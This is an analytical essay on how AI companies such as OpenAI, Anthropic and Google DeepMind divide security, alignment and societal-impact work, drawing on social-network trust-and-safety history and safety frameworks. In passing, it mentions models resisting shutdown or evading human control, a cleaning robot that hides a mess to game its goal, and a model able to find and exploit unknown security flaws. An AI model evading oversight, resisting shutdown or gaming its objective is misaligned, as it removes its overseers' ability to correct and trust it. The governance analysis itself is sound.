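The Wall Street Journal reported on 1 October that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. They had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation, according to Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026). In an open letter a week later, the three denied mishandling sensitive information. OpenAI replied that a "thorough investigation" had found violations of "clear policies", as CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026) reported.

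Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him it had dismissed him over how he communicated with METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. OpenAI had brought METR in to investigate the Hugging Face breach, and Korbak said talking to METR was his job. Balesni had worked with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems easy to monitor, and according to the letter, he had removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) also quotes Balesni's view that OpenAI dismissed them for "prioritizing safety over the near-term interests of OpenAI as a corporation". OpenAI said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

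Outsiders can't tell which account is right, because OpenAI hasn't published what the researchers shared or which rule they broke. If OpenAI is right, the case mostly shows that safety researchers have to follow confidentiality rules like other employees. If the researchers are right, the conflict was between safety and the company's commercial interests. Neither account describes a security team defeating an alignment team, so the case is weak evidence that one safety aim crowds out another.

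It is better evidence that the boundary between security and alignment work needs a written rule. An outside investigator of an alignment failure needs to see how the company's systems broke, but a security department would want to keep that information inside the company. Suppose an investigator asks for the log of an attack that exploited a hole in the company's network. If the company has named a person who decides within a day what the investigator may see, a researcher at the company can ask that person. Otherwise, the researcher has to guess, and may learn only afterwards that sharing the log was a firing offence. Putting both groups under one vice president creates a person who could write the rule, but doesn't ensure that they will.

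The three researchers addressed their letter to the board's Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and a Mission Advisory Council. They said they feared their dismissal had made former colleagues afraid to speak freely about safety. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, made a similar complaint in 2024, when he told Fortune of a "chilling effect" on staff who tried to publish research on the risks of AGI. He also thought the communications and lobbying departments had gained influence over what was fit to publish. The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks* reports that OpenAI had dismissed two researchers with ties to its safety teams earlier that year, also over alleged leaks.

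Zafar's *OpenAI Fires Members Of Team Responsible For Preventing Software Theft* relays a report that OpenAI also dismissed security staff. They were members of its insider risk team, which works to stop model weights and other secrets from leaking. The reported dismissals suggest that alignment researchers don't always lose out to security.

David Robinson, who had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, resigned in the same period. Explaining his decision in The Atlantic, he wrote that OpenAI had "thrived by trial and error", but that this was no longer good enough as the technology became more powerful. He thought his former colleagues were smart and hard-working, but he also thought the company was rushing from one launch to the next. He argued that AI developers should copy nuclear power plants by planning slowly and having enough layers of backup that one person's mistake can't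 cause a disaster.

According to Constantin, OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring of models. It also said it was making sure its models didn't become more capable than the company could safely manage. That last promise at least addresses Robinson's complaint about speed, but it leaves OpenAI to judge what it can safely manage.

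Robinson complains about haste, which hurts security, alignment and societal impact alike, so reorganising teams wouldn't fix it. But his nuclear comparison is relevant to team structure, because layers of backup only help if they fail independently. Two reviewers who report to the same executive and use the same test results may make the same mistake, in which case the second review adds little. A company that took the comparison seriously would assign at least some of its checks to independent teams, even if this meant doing some work twice.

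### How Anthropic and Google DeepMind divide the work

Anthropic bundles different aims than OpenAI does. In March 2026, it announced the Anthropic Institute, which joins its Frontier Red Team, Societal Impacts and Economic Research teams. Co-founder Jack Clark leads the institute under a new title, Head of Public Benefit. Its staff are engineers, economists and social scientists, and it is also starting work on forecasting AI progress and on how AI will interact with the legal system.

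| Aim | OpenAI, since July 2026 | Anthropic, since March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Security: attacks on systems | Separate Security department | Outside the institute |
| Security: misuse of models | Safety Systems, under the head of research and safety | Research in the institute, enforcement in Safeguards |
| Alignment | Under the head of research and safety | Separate Alignment team |
| Societal impact | No department of that name | The institute, plus Safeguards for harms such as child safety |

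OpenAI has grouped the people who change its models to prevent misuse or misalignment, while Anthropic's institute groups people who study how models affect the world, including computer networks and wages. The institute's stated goal is to tell the public what the company learns while building AI. Economists and security researchers can both contribute to that, even if they never work on the same problem.

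Holmstrom and Milgrom would probably worry about this combination, since hacking ability is much easier to measure than AI's effects on society. A demonstration that a model can break into a bank also makes a better headline than a careful study of how junior lawyers learn their trade. Anthropic has kept some protection against this. The three teams still have their own names, and the research agenda Anthropic (2026) published in May has separate sections on the economy and on AI's effects on people. The agenda's detailed economic questions include how anyone will become an expert if AI takes over the junior jobs in which people now learn.

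The work is also less separate from alignment than it looks on the organisation chart. The agenda includes which values AI systems express, how these relate to their training, and how people can keep control of AI that improves itself. Alignment researchers study these questions too, so Anthropic will need the two groups to talk to each other or risk duplicating work.

Anthropic made a separate Public Policy team, under Sarah Heck, responsible for its policy positions on subjects such as export controls and infrastructure. This could help the institute's credibility, because a researcher who finds that AI is putting people out of work doesn't have to report to the person who lobbies for the company. But the institute still belongs to Anthropic, and one of Anthropic's founders runs it.

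Google DeepMind's job postings suggest that its different kinds of safety work share a decision-making body but not a team. Its responsibility and safety council can compare societal effects with misuse without managing the people who work on either. How well this works depends on whether the council can delay a product, and job postings are a poor source of evidence on that.

The Anthropic Institute raises the same question, because a group whose main task is to inform the public could publish excellent research that has no effect on the company's products. Anthropic has tried to prevent this by hiring Zoë Hitzig to connect its economic research with how it trains models. It also expects the institute's work to inform the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to keep the company focused on humanity's long-term interests. Anthropic says the institute will shape its decisions, but only one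 of its two examples involves a model release. Research on cyber threats may change how it releases a model, while economic research may lead it to share data it would otherwise keep private.

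## What happened to trust-and-safety teams

Online marketplaces and social networks grouped different kinds of safety work together long before modern chatbots. A typical trust-and-safety team dealt with fraud, abuse, harmful content and child protection, and at some companies it shared a boss with the security team. Facebook and Twitter later reorganized or cut these teams, which provides some evidence of how such changes affect each kind of work.

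### From missing parcels to hate speech

The first trust-and-safety problems came from trade between strangers. In the discussion *Considering Trust and Safety's Past, Present, and Future* (Jackson, 2025), former Facebook data scientist Jeff Allen points out that eBay's buyers feared paying for something that never arrived. eBay also had to stop people from selling illegal goods. eBay's *Trust & Safety* page describes a single team that sets trading rules, teaches users to trade safely, develops ways to fight fraud and works with law enforcement.

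A single team made sense because one dishonest seller could create several kinds of work. A seller who takes money for a camera he doesn't own breaks eBay's rules, defrauds a buyer and gives the police a reason to ask eBay for his records.

Other companies took up this work gradually. Almost none had a dedicated team before the early 2000s, according to TSPA's *The Evolution of Trust & Safety*. TSPA notes elsewhere that early teams dealt with fraud, phishing, spam, trolling and malware. The category therefore included both security problems, such as malware, and other problems, such as trolling, from the start.

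Social networks then widened this work to include harms to society. The law professor Danielle Citron, who advised several of these companies, recalled in the same discussion that in 2009 Twitter had two people working on abuse and cared mainly about spam, impersonation and copyright. Citron dates the big increase in money and staff to around 2014, when attacks on women in gaming and on celebrities made advertisers complain. Allen added that employees had often warned about a problem for a year before a scandal made executives listen. So the list of harms grew mostly because companies gave each new problem to people who already handled similar ones, and nobody seems to have first worked out which harms belonged together.

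*Introduction to Trust and Safety*, by Stamos, Grossman and Pfefferkorn, distinguishes the field from information security. A hacker who extracts private data from a social network's database creates a security problem, because the hack forces the system to do something its engineers never intended. Sending a threat through the same network is a trust-and-safety problem, since the sender is using the network as designed. Attacks on an AI company's systems differ from misuse of its models in nearly the same way.

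Alex Stamos ran security at Yahoo and then at Facebook, where he expected to spend most of his time on hackers. He concluded that most of the harm people suffer online comes from abuse that takes no technical skill.

A team's original department also influenced what it measured. Charlotte Willner, who used to run trust-and-safety operations at Pinterest, told Stamos's class that these teams often grow out of customer support. Others come from security engineering or the legal department. Customer-support managers track how quickly staff reply and how often users reopen a complaint. A team that inherits those measures could answer every harassment report within an hour while harassment on the site doubles.

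### Shared investigators and tools

Stamos and colleagues use an invented video app, SnickSnack, to explain the benefits of a joint team. A manager who checks reviewers' work notices a dozen seemingly unrelated accounts posting similar videos of children dancing. None of the videos breaks the app's rules, and the manager has no access to the data that might link the accounts.

The manager passes the case to an investigator, who finds that all the accounts came from the same phone. She gets permission to read the owner's messages and discovers that he is offering meetings with the children for money. A company lawyer reports this to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, as US law requires, and contacts the FBI. Engineers later improve the software that detects fake accounts.

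Most of this would work for other harms too. The tool that traces accounts to one phone could also expose a fraudster or a political troll, and the FBI can use the same contact for every kind of crime. A company that built separate investigation teams for fraud, child safety and elections would have to pay for three versions of the tool. But Stamos and colleagues say this is how the process should work in theory, and that it has often failed in practice.

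*I Tend to Run to Problems That People Run Away From* (Shulruff and Menking, 2026) draws on interviews with trust-and-safety professionals. Around 2014, one of them was removing ISIS execution videos, which users uploaded again as fast as his team took them down. He asked the engineers for a tool that could find every copy at once. He thought even a thousand people could never have caught them all by hand. The two groups had to work together because the reviewers understood the problem and the engineers could solve it, but they did not necessarily need to have the same boss.

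A joint team still has to divide its attention among harms. Stamos and colleagues observe that companies commonly spend most of their time on problems in the languages their executives speak, and in rich countries where the press and politicians are watching. Serious abuse elsewhere may go unaddressed. A separate security department wouldn't prevent this, because the neglected problems fall under the same aim as the ones that get attention.

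### Facebook scatters its security staff

Stamos's job at Facebook combined security with some trust-and-safety work. His staff investigated the Russian propaganda campaign around the 2016 US election. Its operators could open fake accounts, so they didn't need to hack Facebook. In September 2017, he announced that the company had found hundreds of these accounts and about $100,000 in ad spending.

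Stamos reported to Sheryl Sandberg, the chief operating officer, who also ran the legal and policy departments and most of the safety teams. Stamos said Sandberg was in charge of whatever Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, didn't consider critical. The heads of the product teams decided which features to build and how to measure success. Facebook had therefore bundled security with much of its safety work, but in a part of the company with little say over its products.

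This arrangement also put both sides of a dispute under one executive. Stamos wanted to tell the public more about the Russian campaign, and Sandberg's policy staff wanted to be more cautious, according to PYMNTS's *Facebook’s Chief Security Officer Steps Down*. A shared boss can settle such a dispute quickly, but people above her may never hear of it. Stamos writes that the board first learned of the investigation from his briefing in September 2017, six months after it began. The security team had already detected Russian activity in March 2016, but Zuckerberg and Sandberg only found out nine months later, according to a book cited by Columbia Journalism Review.

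Facebook gave Stamos's daily duties to others in December 2017. In January 2018, it moved most of his staff into groups under other executives. His team shrank from 120 people to three, over his objections, according to a New York Times report cited by Fortune (2018).

Most of the staff who left Facebook's security team as it shrank to three people kept their jobs and moved to other managers. When Stamos confirmed in August that he was leaving, Facebook told Axios, in *Facebook security chief leaves after a bruising year* (2018), that it wouldn't appoint a successor. It had embedded its security engineers, analysts and investigators in product and engineering teams "to better address the emerging security threats we face". OpenAI defended its July 2026 merger with much the same argument.

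There is little evidence on whether the move helped. The day before he confirmed this, Facebook announced that it had removed 32 pages and accounts it suspected of political manipulation, so investigations evidently continued after the team broke up. ITPro's *Facebook restructures security teams, displacing over 2 dozen employees* reports that Facebook also disclosed a breach in 2018 that exposed tens of millions of accounts. To blame the reorganisation for the breach, we would need to know when the flaw appeared and whether the old team would have caught it. The article's title suggests that Facebook later rearranged its security staff again.

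Facebook was also expanding its trust-and-safety work in this period. Allen recalls what he still considers "a beautiful moment", when the company told every product team to set up its own group for "integrity", Facebook's word for much of this work. He joined the Pages group, which covered the feature that Russian operators had used to reach more than 100 million Americans.

Ari Waldman, a law professor who studies how technology companies respond to regulation, is less impressed. He told Jackson that a company can create as many teams as it likes and then ignore them. He added that whoever runs a function whose budget is split among four departments has to beg four people for money. Jackson replied that Facebook's teams did win some changes to its algorithms and design between 2018 and 2020. This suggests that embedding can work while executives care about the problem, but leaves the work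 vulnerable when they lose interest.

### Facebook dissolves Civic Integrity

Facebook's Civic Integrity team had roughly 300 people working on elections around the world and on the company's influence in politically fragile countries such as Myanmar. In December 2020, a month after the US presidential election, Facebook dispersed them into a larger organisation called Central Integrity, as The Information's *Facebook Splits Up Unit At Center of Contested Election Decisions* reported. Guy Rosen, a vice president, ran Central Integrity. Civic Integrity's head, Samidh Chakrabarti, was expected to look for another role.

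This was a fairly pure example of bundling, because a team devoted to one kind of societal impact joined a general unit with many other responsibilities.

Frances Haugen, a product manager on the team, accused Facebook on *60 Minutes* in 2021 of putting profit before safety. She also said that the company had introduced safety measures for the election and then withdrawn them, which made the network less safe before the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. Vice reported that executives disbanded the team because they believed they had done their duty once the election passed without major incident.

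"We didn't dissolve that team," Monika Bickert, Facebook's head of content policy, said of Civic Integrity in an interview transcribed by Media Matters. She said the company had built a bigger team and made Civic Integrity part of it. In its full reply, published by CBS News as *Facebook's response to 60 Minutes' report, "The Facebook Whistleblower"*, the company said it had adjusted its emergency measures in response to what it saw on the network and kept the necessary ones through February. It blamed the January 6 attack on the people who broke the law and the leaders who incited them.

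The team may have joined a bigger one, as Bickert says, and election work may still have suffered, as Haugen says. What happened to the staff is better evidence than either description. Allen says Facebook told roughly half of the people working on civic integrity that it had no integrity jobs for them and that they should find other work in the company. He left Facebook in 2019, so he presumably heard this from former colleagues.

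More than 300 people from across Meta belonged to its election team in 2020. By the 2022 midterms, about 60 focused primarily on elections, while others split their time with other projects, according to Editor & Publisher's *As midterms loom, elections are no longer top priority for Meta CEO*.

This probably overstates the decline. If 240 others each spent a quarter of their time on elections in 2022, they would add the equivalent of 60 full-time staff and bring the total to 120. Some of the 300 may also have worked on elections only part-time, and a company may reasonably assign fewer people to a midterm than to a presidential election. Even so, people with several projects are the ones the multitask problem affects.

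The Civic Integrity case is fairly good evidence that a societal-impact team can lose people after it joins a larger safety unit, but much weaker evidence that the merger caused the loss. Facebook might have cut election work anyway once the election was over, especially as American conservatives were accusing social networks of censorship. The timing also doesn't show that the merger made the Capitol attack more likely, because withdrawing emergency measures and reorganising staff were separate decisions.

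Being a separate unit did not protect another team at the same company. In 2022 Meta, formerly Facebook, disbanded its Responsible Innovation team, which looked for ethical problems in Meta's products. Fortune (2022) links the closure to cost-cutting as profits and the share price fell. Since the company merged one societal-impact team and closed another, executives' support may well have mattered more than either team's place on the organisation chart.

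### Twitter under a new owner

Twitter had given this work unusual support before 2022. Citron credits its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, with empowering the general counsel, Vijaya Gadde, to work on abuse across the safety and product teams. Elon Musk bought the company in October 2022. Within months he had disbanded its Trust and Safety Council, a group of outside advisers that included Citron, and made deep cuts to the internal moderation staff, according to EMARKETER. He also expanded Community Notes, which lets users add corrections to misleading posts.

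Musk's cuts are a poor test of bundling because he changed so much at once. He wanted less moderation, and he could have cut separate teams for fraud, hate speech and elections as easily as a joint one. The case shows that a structure that depends on one executive's support can disappear when that executive leaves.

Later events weakened a popular argument for trust-and-safety work, that it pays for itself by keeping advertisers happy. Jackson (2025) writes in *A Realist Perspective on Trust & Safety* that Twitter's revenue fell as users and advertisers left. By July 2025, however, some advertisers seemed to be returning and the company's valuation seemed to be improving. Meta's share price reached a record after the company relaxed its rules on hate speech in January 2025.

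Neither company's finances show whether users suffered more abuse. To measure that, researchers would have to sample posts from before and after the change and judge them all by the same rules. They would also have to measure different harms separately, because Community Notes may help with a false claim in a public post but does nothing for someone who receives threats in private messages.

### Forty thousand people

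*Content Moderation Futures* (2025) notes that Meta reports a combined "safety and security" team of 40,000 people, and cites TSPA's estimate that over 100,000 people work in trust and safety worldwide. Meta's figure also covers security, so the two almost certainly count different things and don't show that Meta employs up to 40% of the profession.

In its reply to Haugen, Facebook said that over 35,000 people had worked on safety and security before the 2020 election. Outsiders can learn little from that total about the groups that critics and former staff worried about.

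| Group at Facebook | People | Compared with 35,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Moderators it promised to hire after users broadcast rapes live | 3,000 | 8.6% |
| Civic Integrity in 2020 | About 300 | 0.9% |
| Stamos's team before its breakup | 120 | 0.3% |

Facebook's reported total of safety staff rose from over 35,000 before the 2020 election to 40,000 by 2025, although the company dissolved Civic Integrity and closed Responsible Innovation in between. Both the growth and the losses may be real, because the total combines different kinds of safety work. Facebook could have dismissed everyone in Civic Integrity, hired 300 people to look for nudity and reported the same total. A reader who sees only the growth in the total would conclude that every kind of safety work had grown.

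Companies should be able to break down some of the total easily. By the mid-2010s, the biggest social media companies had hundreds of employees and thousands of contractors doing trust-and-safety work, according to *The Evolution of Trust and Safety* (Citron and Waldman, 2026). A company can count its employees and contractors separately. It can also count the people who review posts, write software or answer police requests, because these are different jobs.

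Splitting the total by type of harm is much harder. An engineer who builds a detector for fake accounts helps stop fraud, spam and election interference at the same time. Security engineers embedded in a product team may also spend half their time on ordinary product work. A company could ask its staff to estimate how they divide their hours, but the estimates would be rough, and managers would have an incentive to inflate them.

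Even a perfect breakdown of staff would count each person equally, though the engineers who built a tool to find copies of ISIS videos may have achieved more than hundreds of extra reviewers. Citron's related complaint is that Facebook hired 3,000 moderators to deal with the consequences of its live video product when it should have slowed down and reconsidered the product.

### Prevalence and what it misses

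Prevalence, the share of views that contain violating content, is a better measure than headcount. A company estimates it by having reviewers check a random sample of views. If five of 10,000 sampled views contain hate speech, prevalence is 0.05%. On a network with a billion views a day, that would be about 500,000 views of hate speech daily.

Prevalence has advantages over simpler counts. The number of posts a company removes can rise because its software has improved or because users are posting more abuse. User complaints are also unreliable because, as Stamos and colleagues point out, a product can harm people who don't use it. Random sampling also picks up violations that nobody reported.

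Sampling works best for harms that are common and visible in a single post, such as nudity, spam or racial slurs. Rare harms require enormous samples. If one view in ten million shows the sexual abuse of a child, a network with a billion daily views will show such material 100 times a day, but a sample of 10,000 views would have only about one chance in a thousand of including it.

Other harms show up only when someone looks at several posts together. Reviewers would not have counted any of SnickSnack's dancing videos as violations, although the man behind them was selling access to the children. Russian operators' posts could look like those of ordinary Americans, and the deception was in who had written them. An average can also hide harassment. A thousand threats to one woman could ruin her life but make up only 0.0001% of a billion views.

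Averages across countries cause a similar problem. Suppose 99% of views are in English, with a hate speech prevalence of 0.05%, and 1% are in a language the company has neglected, with a prevalence of 1%. The overall figure is about 0.06%, so an executive would see only a slightly worse average even though users of the neglected language see hate speech twenty times as often as English users.

A company can also reduce prevalence by changing its rules. If it allows an insult it used to ban, views of that insult stop counting as violations. This is a serious problem for comparisons of Meta or Twitter before and after their policy changes.

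Facebook once partly dealt with these weaknesses by using a grid that plotted how badly a problem harmed its victims against how far Facebook's product was responsible for it. Sextortion, where someone threatens to publish a victim's sexual images, scored high on responsibility because the product made it possible. Terrorism scored lower because it might have happened anyway. Stamos and colleagues recommend setting priorities by severity, responsibility and prevalence together. Someone still has to judge how many insults are as bad as one case of sextortion, but this method at least makes that judgement explicit.

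Surveys can reveal harms that no rule covers, because users can describe bad experiences in their own words. Allen believes layoffs at Meta hit the user researchers who ran such surveys especially hard. He also cites reporting in The Washington Post that company lawyers restricted what the remaining researchers could ask. If so, Meta kept counting known kinds of violations while becoming less able to discover new problems.

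### What people in the profession report

Several groups of researchers have interviewed trust-and-safety staff about these changes. For *The End of Trust and Safety?* (2025), a study of the profession after the layoffs of 2022 and 2023, Moran and colleagues interviewed 20 people from gaming, marketplace and AI companies. They found that disturbing material, insecure jobs and public misunderstanding harmed staff wellbeing, and that staff depended heavily on other teams and felt the weight of their responsibility. Jackson quotes one participant who suspected that companies were testing "how little moderation they can do" around elections.

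Between June 2023 and July 2024, Shulruff and Menking interviewed 47 current and former trust-and-safety professionals, whom they recruited at industry events and through other participants. Most were or had been managers or directors, and nearly three quarters had at least ten years' experience. Many said colleagues elsewhere in the company saw them as a cost or as people who block new products. They felt responsible for users' safety but had limited power to change what harmed users. They still found ways to work across departments, often by explaining the concerns of lawyers, engineers and users to one another.

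These samples can't show how common such experiences are. All but two of Shulruff and Menking's participants still worked in trust and safety or a closely related technology job, so the study largely leaves out people who had left the field. Content reviewers who work for contractors are also underrepresented, although they do much of the work. Interviewees also tend to describe their own motives favorably. Shulruff and Menking's participants most often said they wanted to protect users, whereas an earlier study with 64 interviews concluded that trust-and-safety staff mainly protect their companies.

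The complaint about power is at least consistent across sources. *Trust and Safety: What's in a name?*, another interview study, finds that staff lack the visibility, resources and authority to do their job properly. The 5Rights Foundation, which campaigns for children's rights online, reports similar testimony from current and former staff. A broad title such as "trust and safety" evidently doesn't give staff that authority.

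People disagree about whether the layoffs cut these teams more deeply than others. One of Shulruff and Menking's interviewees said that trust and safety is "usually really gutted". Allen thought companies had cut fairly evenly across departments, with user research and partnerships at Meta as the main exceptions. Settling this would take staff numbers for every department before and after the layoffs, which companies rarely publish.

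Citron and Waldman argue that the field is turning into compliance rather than collapsing, with paperwork replacing collaboration. Platformer's *Trust and safety workers on why they're not speaking out* describes a similar shift away from human rights. Compliance can protect a team, since a company that must file a report needs someone to write it. But Jackson notes that some observers fear companies will then concentrate on problems they can measure. That would help with spam but do little about harassment that follows someone from one app to another.

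Waldman also objects that when compliance becomes the job of a single department, designers and engineers may stop thinking about safety themselves. He prefers to involve the whole company. Together, this objection and his complaint about split budgets favour the factory auditor's arrangement, in which staff work alongside the people they check but answer to someone else.

### How much of this applies to AI companies

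The history of trust-and-safety teams applies best to the misuse of AI. If a scammer has a chatbot write phishing emails, an investigator can trace his accounts much as SnickSnack's investigator did. AI companies have good reason to use the same tools in their work on fraud, child safety and political manipulation. OpenAI still has a department called trust and safety.

AI companies can measure prevalence too, by sampling conversations and counting those in which the model helped with something forbidden. The measure still has its weaknesses, though, and a single conversation seldom reveals bias. If a chatbot gives a woman cautious career advice, a reviewer can't tell whether it would have given a man the same advice. To find out, the company would have to compare many answers to questions that differ only in the user's gender. A team that relied on prevalence alone could therefore miss most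 discrimination.

Headcounts are probably even less informative at AI companies. Social networks need many reviewers because users write the content, and the company can only remove posts, restrict them or redesign the product around them. A chatbot's answers come from the company's own model, which engineers can retrain before anyone uses it. Ten people with access to the training process may therefore prevent more harm than a thousand reviewers, if the company lets them change the model.

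What happened to Civic Integrity is a reasonable warning for staff who work on bias or elections at an AI company. Their work is politically contentious, hard to measure and easy to treat as finished once a particular event has passed. All three problems affect security against intruders less, although a security chief can lose his team too, as Stamos did.

Social networks have no close equivalent to alignment. The nearest is probably the design of the system that chooses which posts people see. In 2018, Facebook changed this system to favour posts that start conversations, especially between friends and family. Critics said the change spread divisive material, because angry posts also start conversations. Facebook replied that the change was good for people's wellbeing and that polarisation in the United States had been growing for decades. If the critics were right, Facebook had specified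 the wrong goal, much like the designers of the cleaning robot that covers up a mess. But trust-and-safety teams never had a large group of researchers devoted to that kind of problem, so we can't tell from their history whether alignment would gain or lose from sharing a department with security and societal impact.

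## Who answers for which harm

Trust-and-safety staff often complained that they were responsible for protecting users but lacked the authority to do it. AI companies have put some of that authority in writing, in safety frameworks that list the harms that can hold up a release and, less consistently, the people who decide.

### The harms on the list

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers only "severe harm", which means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI tracks three abilities that could lead to it: helping to make biological or chemical weapons, hacking, and speeding up AI research. If a model reaches the "High" level in any of these, OpenAI promises adequate safeguards before release, and at the "Critical" level, during development too.

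A risk must meet five criteria to join this list. There must be a plausible route to the harm, OpenAI must be able to measure the ability behind it, and the harm must be severe. The harm must also be new, meaning nobody could have caused it in the same way with the tools of 2021, and it must be immediate or impossible to remedy.

Most societal harms fail at least one of these tests. Job losses might well cost hundreds of billions of dollars, but they build up over years, and governments can retrain or compensate people. Hiring software that rejects women harms applicants one at a time, and employers discriminated long before AI. The measurement test also puts societal impact at a disadvantage, much as the multitask model predicts. But OpenAI has a fair reason for that test, since engineers can't enforce a threshold on something they can't measure.

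Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is also limited to catastrophes, such as threats to human existence. Its thresholds cover chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and AI that automates research. Anthropic leaves other harms to its usage policy and societal-impact research. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) covers misuse for weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation, and has a second group of thresholds for automated research and misalignment.

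OpenAI wrote a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, for regulators in California and the European Union. Its threshold is much lower, at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. A cyberattack that cost $5 billion would meet this threshold but fall far short of severe harm under the first document.

| Harm | OpenAI's own framework | OpenAI's framework for regulators | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
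|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Threshold | Threshold | Threshold | Threshold |
| Cyberattacks | Threshold | Threshold | No separate threshold | Threshold |
| AI that automates AI research | Threshold | Part of loss of control | Threshold | Threshold |
| Models that evade human control | Mostly under study | Exploratory thresholds | Threshold | Early-warning threshold |
| Mass manipulation | Removed in 2025 | Named, but no threshold | None | Exploratory threshold |
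| Bias, privacy and job losses | None | None | None | None |

A researcher at these companies who finds that a model can help build a bioweapon can point to a threshold in the framework and insist on a delay. A bias researcher can't do this, though executives can still choose to delay a biased model. NVIDIA's ethics review for large-scale discrimination shows that a company could write such a rule for bias.

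In these documents, good defences against theft of model weights are among the conditions for going ahead, although theft itself isn't on the list of harms. If a model reaches OpenAI's High level in biology, for example, OpenAI requires both strong security and safeguards against misuse. Bundling makes sense here, because anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the company's filters.

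Alignment gets less protection in OpenAI's framework. The blog post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that only the cyber category triggers safeguards against misalignment. A model that reaches the High level for speeding up AI research requires only better security. If a model with High ability in any category can also act alone for long periods, OpenAI lists a report on misalignment safeguards as a potential response, not a requirement.

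### What happened to persuasion

Fortune's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025) reported that OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework's categories in April 2025. The company said that persuasion didn't fit its criteria, including its definition of severe harm, and that many of the problems needed society-wide solutions.

OpenAI assigned the work to other policies. Its rules for model behaviour forbid the use of its products to manipulate political views, its usage rules ban political campaigning and lobbying, and its investigators look for propaganda operations. OpenAI also said it would keep studying bias in its products and its models' effects on emotional wellbeing. Under its usage rules, it could still close the account of someone who ran a propaganda campaign. But if a test showed that a new model was twice as persuasive as the last, no threshold in the framework would require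 OpenAI to do anything before release.

Five months later, Google DeepMind (2025) did the opposite and added a threshold for "harmful manipulation". Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) describes this as misuse of a model to substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. A spokesperson told Axios that the company had developed new tests, some with human participants.

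In one such study, released in March 2026, researchers recorded participants' attitudes, randomly assigned them to an AI model or to a comparison without AI, and then measured their attitudes and behaviour again. Google DeepMind (2026) measured both how well manipulation works and how often a model attempts it, but still calls the threshold "exploratory".

OpenAI restored manipulation as a risk category in May 2026, in the framework for regulators. The most likely reason is the law, since OpenAI hadn't restored it in its own framework. The category includes election interference and is listed alongside cyberattacks and weapons, but it is the only one of the four without levels. OpenAI says its approach is still at an early stage and that monitoring after release may work better than testing before it.

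OpenAI has a point about monitoring, because a campaign may become visible only when someone looks at many posts together, as with the Russian posts on Facebook. But monitoring after release comes too late to delay it. Google DeepMind's study suggests that a company can learn something useful before release, and a company could easily do that and monitor afterwards.

The company therefore set a threshold for this harm, removed it, and later covered the harm again without one, while using the word "safety" throughout. Anyone who wants to know whether a company takes manipulation seriously has to check which document covers it and what that document requires.

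### Who can say no

At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results and safeguards, then makes a recommendation. The chief executive or their appointee makes the final decision and can accept whatever risk remains. OpenAI states that its leaders can also decide without the group, which cannot "filibuster". Those leaders choose the group's members, who serve one-year terms.

The board's Safety and Security Committee can review these decisions and demand reports. The board can reverse a decision, but only if it hears about the problem in time. Facebook's board learned of the Russian campaign months late. OpenAI reduces this risk a little by letting employees request a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation.

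The committee's name also sounds broader than its duties under OpenAI's two frameworks. It oversees decisions about severe risks and sees major changes to the framework for regulators. Neither framework requires anyone to tell the committee that a model gives worse advice to one ethnic group, or that teenagers are becoming dependent on a chatbot, though the committee may ask about such things anyway.

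At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the Responsible Scaling Policy, approve each Risk Report and make the final decision on what it means for development and releases. Anthropic publishes these reports on the dangers of its models every three to six months. The officer must also make sure that the policy gets "sufficient resources", a job that belongs to the chief executive at OpenAI.

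Neither company says how much is sufficient. OpenAI's old promise to give 20% of its computing power to one alignment team was much easier to check. Anthropic's officer is responsible for both security and alignment, so they could shift money from one to the other and still meet the duty as written.

Anthropic limits the officer's power in some ways. Staff can report suspected violations to an executive who doesn't report to the officer, and complaints about the officer must also reach a board member. In April 2026, Anthropic gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request an outside review of a Risk Report. If Anthropic justifies going ahead largely by arguing that rivals' models are dangerous anyway, both the board and the trust must approve.

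Google DeepMind is the vaguest of the three. In one footnote, it leaves a decision about low-risk releases to "the appropriate governance function", without saying which body that is. A researcher at GovAI, which studies AI policy, complains in *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* that the governance section doesn't identify who can block a release or what happens when teams disagree. The responsibility and safety council mentioned in the company's job postings may have the power to block releases, but outsiders can't tell.

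All three companies also let themselves take competitors into account. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic used to promise to pause development if it couldn't put adequate protections in place. Since February 2026, it has separated what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It argues that if only careful companies paused, the least careful ones would set the pace of development. It still promises to delay in some situations, such as when it has clear evidence of a significant lead.

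OpenAI may lower its requirements if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It must announce the change publicly and stay more protective than the rival. Google DeepMind can also consider what other public models can do when deciding whether a risk of misuse is acceptable.

A rival's dangerous model may make OpenAI's safeguards against bioweapons less useful, because a terrorist can use the rival's model instead, but it doesn't make OpenAI's own model less likely to deceive its users. A company that relaxes all its safeguards together because of competition would therefore give up some protection for no good reason. OpenAI's rule for exceptions at least applies to one category at a time.

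### A model that reached the top level

OpenAI's framework had its first real test at the Critical level in the summer of 2026. In *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026), OpenAI confirmed its earlier suspicion that its model Astra had reached this level for hacking. Given the right tools, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without human guidance. OpenAI said it had delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks while it improved the safeguards.

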